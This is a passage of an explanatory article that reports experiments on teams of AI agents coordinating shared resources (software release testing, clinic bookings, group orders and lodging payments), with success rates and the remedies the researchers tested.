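A second experiment suggests that a clear goal can be enough. Four agents each have a software change to test and merge before a release deadline. The system delays requests that exceed its testing capacity, and a change that waits too long misses the release. In one scenario, the tests need 130 minutes on a single machine and only 105 are available. Teams achieved 81 percent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78 percent with Sonnet 5, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 92 and 93 percent, respectively.

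Teams of both models reached 97 percent when they had a lead, a stated order of priority and an early decision to drop the last change. Without a lead, Opus 5 teams did about as well when the agents knew the order, and Sonnet 5 teams did about as well when the agents knew the order and had instructions to drop the last change.

Appointing a lead alone may not help much. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports that, across 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents, naming one agent as coordinator didn't reliably improve success. Those agents were working on a common task, so they may have had less need for someone to decide whose work to sacrifice.

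Messages don't always help either. In a third experiment, agents tried to get urgent patients into a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone else's routine appointment. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 69.5 percent of cases with messaging and 81 percent without it. Both groups could read shared patient notes. Agents often offered a later date instead of displacing a routine patient. When agents were explicitly told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5 teams with messaging rose to 95.3 percent.

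### Orders and bookings that everyone shares

Agents obtain some shared resources through a single transaction. In the last experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people send their agents to arrange a meal, a restaurant visit or a trip. A food order has one spending cap for the whole group. For a lodging booking, the travellers' payments must add up exactly to the price.

Suppose four travellers book a house for 400 dollars, and one offers to pay 160 so that the others pay 80 each. If only that traveller's agent changes its entry and the others leave theirs at 100, the payments add up to 460. The booking requires exactly 400, so it fails and nobody has a room, even though every agent entered at least its traveller's share.

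The experiment mainly measured a partial failure, in which an order or booking goes through but ignores somebody's request. In each scenario, one person asks for something specific, such as only a side dish. A single agent serving everyone honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did. In 65 to 77 percent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that violated the request, such as removing the item.

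Timing was a large part of the problem. Agents could place the order while messages were still waiting for them, much as messages in DPBench arrived after the sender had acted. In 94 to 99 percent of completed runs, somebody sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it in time in only 47 to 67 percent. Agents honoured the request 56 to 68 percent of the time if they had received it and 19 to 36 percent of the time if they hadn't.

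The researchers reran failed cases with different remedies:

| Change | Request honoured, Opus 5 | Request honoured, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read all its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and confirmation by its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Many failures disappeared on a second try with nothing changed, so the other results should be compared with the first row. Giving the decision to a lead made almost no difference, because a lead can also place an order before reading what the others want. The rule about reading messages worked because the software enforced it. House rules against checking out early and overriding others also helped the Claude teams, even when the rules were only written in the instructions, but these teams still performed well below the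 single agent.
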